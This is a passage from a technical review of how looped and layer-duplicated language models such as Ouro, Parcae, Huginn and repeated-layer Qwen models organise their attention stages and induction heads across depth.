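| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | Parcae trained with one pass | 0.81 |
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 |

The design determines whether a loop repeats the whole sequence of stages. Ouro has no separate layers before or after its loop, and each loop resembles a complete pass through Llama. The retrofitted Llama runs the first and last stages once, in layers outside the loop, and repeats only the middle stages.

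Two other measurements support this. When Blayney and colleagues trained probes to answer multiple-choice questions from each layer's output, accuracy generally peaked in the middle layers, while logit-lens accuracy rose towards the end. In Ouro's later loops, logit-lens accuracy first fell and then recovered, apparently because the early layers were converting a nearly finished prediction back into a form that the rest of the loop could use.

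The retrofitted model has the highest correlation in the table, but its result is the least informative because it started from the weights of Llama 3.2 1B and inherited much of the similarity. In addition, eight of the 14 layers in its curve lie outside the loop. Ouro and Parcae were trained from scratch, so they are better evidence that the stages can develop independently.

However, Ouro's training scored the output of every loop, which encourages each loop to run all the way to a prediction. Blayney and colleagues trained small models by scoring only the final output. These models had 4, 8 or 12 looped layers, with two separate layers at each end, and always ran four loops. Their attention still settled into a repeating pattern similar to that of an ordinary 12-layer model. The match was weaker in versions that also fed the original input back into every loop, where mainly the last loop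 resembled the ordinary model.

Huginn is a clear exception. It normalises the residual stream in every layer, which prevents massive activations from forming. To test whether this could be the cause, Blayney and colleagues disabled the MLP that produces the massive activations in the retrofitted Llama, and that model's stages no longer resembled those of the ordinary model. Huginn's computation still progresses without the usual attention pattern, since its representations became steadily more useful to the multiple-choice probes over its first ten or so loops.

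Parcae resembles an ordinary model with the same architecture, but that model's stages differ from those in older language models, so the stages may not be universal. Blayney and colleagues attribute the difference to architectural changes, such as extra token embeddings that feed into the attention values.

### A model that runs the sequence twice

Ouro 2.6B is the most direct evidence that training history can change where a whole stage occurs. Its developers trained a 24-layer model, then duplicated the layers to make 48 and continued training. When Blayney and colleagues plotted the two halves of the 48-layer block separately, each half closely matched the full Llama sequence, so early-stage attention appears at the bottom of the stack and again just past the middle.

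Relative depth is not a reliable guide to a model built by copying or looping layers. A layer at 0.45 of the block resembles one near the end of an ordinary model, and a layer at 0.55 resembles one near the start. Someone who didn't know how the model was built could easily mistake this pattern for a new kind of stage in deeper models.

The stages can also drift if a model runs more loops than it did in training. If the whole looped block leaves its input unchanged, every layer receives the same input on the next loop, and because its weights are also the same, its heads attend in the same way. Retrofitted Llama, Parcae and Huginn quickly approach such a fixed cycle. Ouro does not, and its stages drift in the extra loops.

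To isolate the cause, Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae models in which a single number, ρ, controls how much of the residual stream carries over from one loop to the next. Although training used at most 16 loops, the stages stayed almost the same up to 128 loops with ρ at 0.25. With ρ at 1.0, they drifted considerably. The same layer can therefore keep or lose its function depending on how the loops connect.

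### Repeating layers in a finished model

Developers can also deepen a trained model by copying its layers and then continuing training. The Korean company Upstage used this method, called depth up-scaling, to build SOLAR 10.7B in 2023. The success of such a model shows that copied layers are a usable starting point. It is weaker evidence about whether a layer's original function suits its new depth, since the further training can change that function.

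Experiments without further training are a stricter test. In 2024 the independent researcher David Noel Ng repeated a block of seven middle layers in a version of Qwen2-72B without changing any weights, and the resulting model topped a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. In a forum post, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), Ng wrote that performance improved on all the leaderboard's benchmarks. But the model's description, *RYS XLarge*, lists a gain of 17.72% on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, and a loss of 2.05% on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions.

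Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, repeated the experiment on the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, trying every possible block of consecutive layers. Repeating blocks in the middle helped, while repeating layers near either end did harm. The best trade-offs between accuracy and added computation all came from layers 26 to 33, at relative depths of 0.41 to 0.52. Running all eight of these layers twice raised the score on a test of emotional understanding by 0.101, and running only layer 33 twice raised it by 0.095. The original model scored about 0.74 on the same scale in an earlier, smaller version of the test.

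Layer 33 alone provided almost the entire gain, which weakens Ng's explanation that such blocks are circuits that work only as a whole. The gains are also probably somewhat inflated, because Ng picked these blocks from 397 candidates using the same 120 maths questions and 139 social scenarios that measured them.

Other teams found gains from repeating middle layers. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports higher accuracy on part of a multiple-choice test when layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B run twice. The layers that tolerated repetition had similar activations. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) applies one method to the middle four layers of models from seven families, and treats the extra passes as smaller steps along the path the model already follows. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes the gains from a related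 method as modest but consistent.

When Kapl and colleagues repeated four middle layers without further training, the grown models became up to twice as accurate at copying words, but the ordinary model rarely improved. The grown models had already been built by repeating a block of layers, which may have made their layers better suited to another pass.

With further training, the ordinary model also benefited. Kapl and colleagues trained each 24-layer model on a final math-heavy data mixture, either normally or with one block running twice, and tested it on GSM8K.

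| Model | No repeated block | Layers 8–11 run twice | Layers 12–15 run twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.6% | 12.6% | 11.8% |
| Grown | 13.3% | 17.4% | 15.5% |

Shen, Zhao and Li (2026), in *One Model, Two Paths*, found that training a finished model to loop its middle layers can make the model perform worse when it runs those layers only once. Training on the outputs of both single and looped passes greatly reduced the problem. The best weights for a layer used at one depth evidently differ slightly from the best weights for the same layer used at two.

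Parts of a model outside the middle may also tolerate repetition. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, found that duplicating the initial attention layers once or twice often improved performance considerably, even without fine-tuning. They copied only the attention, whereas Ng repeated whole layers, so the harm Ng saw near the input may come partly from repeating the early MLPs.

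None of these experiments on already trained models located individual heads. Higher accuracy shows that a layer can use a residual stream that has already passed through it, but not that its induction or mover heads perform the same function on the second pass.

### Flexible positions, recurring order

The grown model shows that an induction head can work at almost any depth above the first layer or two, as long as the information it needs is already in the residual stream. Its position then depends partly on where training first produced it and where copying put it. Many copies at other depths were still strong after 31 billion tokens of training at full depth, whereas we might expect them to fade if training strongly favoured a single depth.

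Ordinary models are not built by copying layers, so copying does not explain why their induction heads tend to gather in the early-middle layers. Something in normal training must still favour those positions. The grown model shows only that induction heads do not have to be there.

Looped models can also support the opposite conclusion, that stages are a robust feature of inference. Ouro and the small looped models could have divided their work in other ways, yet each loop came to resemble an ordinary model. Even the duplicated Ouro 2.6B goes through the usual sequence of stages twice. Blayney and colleagues regard this division of work as a robust property that emerges from training.

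The two conclusions are compatible if the order of the stages is more stable than their depth. The best evidence for a stable order comes from the repeated middle stages, because the first and last stages could hardly swap positions. But Huginn lacks the pattern and Parcae shows a different one, which suggests that even the order depends on the architecture.

Looped models could also show whether head types follow the stages. Blayney and colleagues trained loops of 4, 8 and 12 layers but measured only the average attention in each layer. If induction heads belong to a particular stage, they should appear at about the same fraction of the loop in all three models. If they need only a previous-token head in an earlier layer, they could appear in the loop's first layers regardless of its length.
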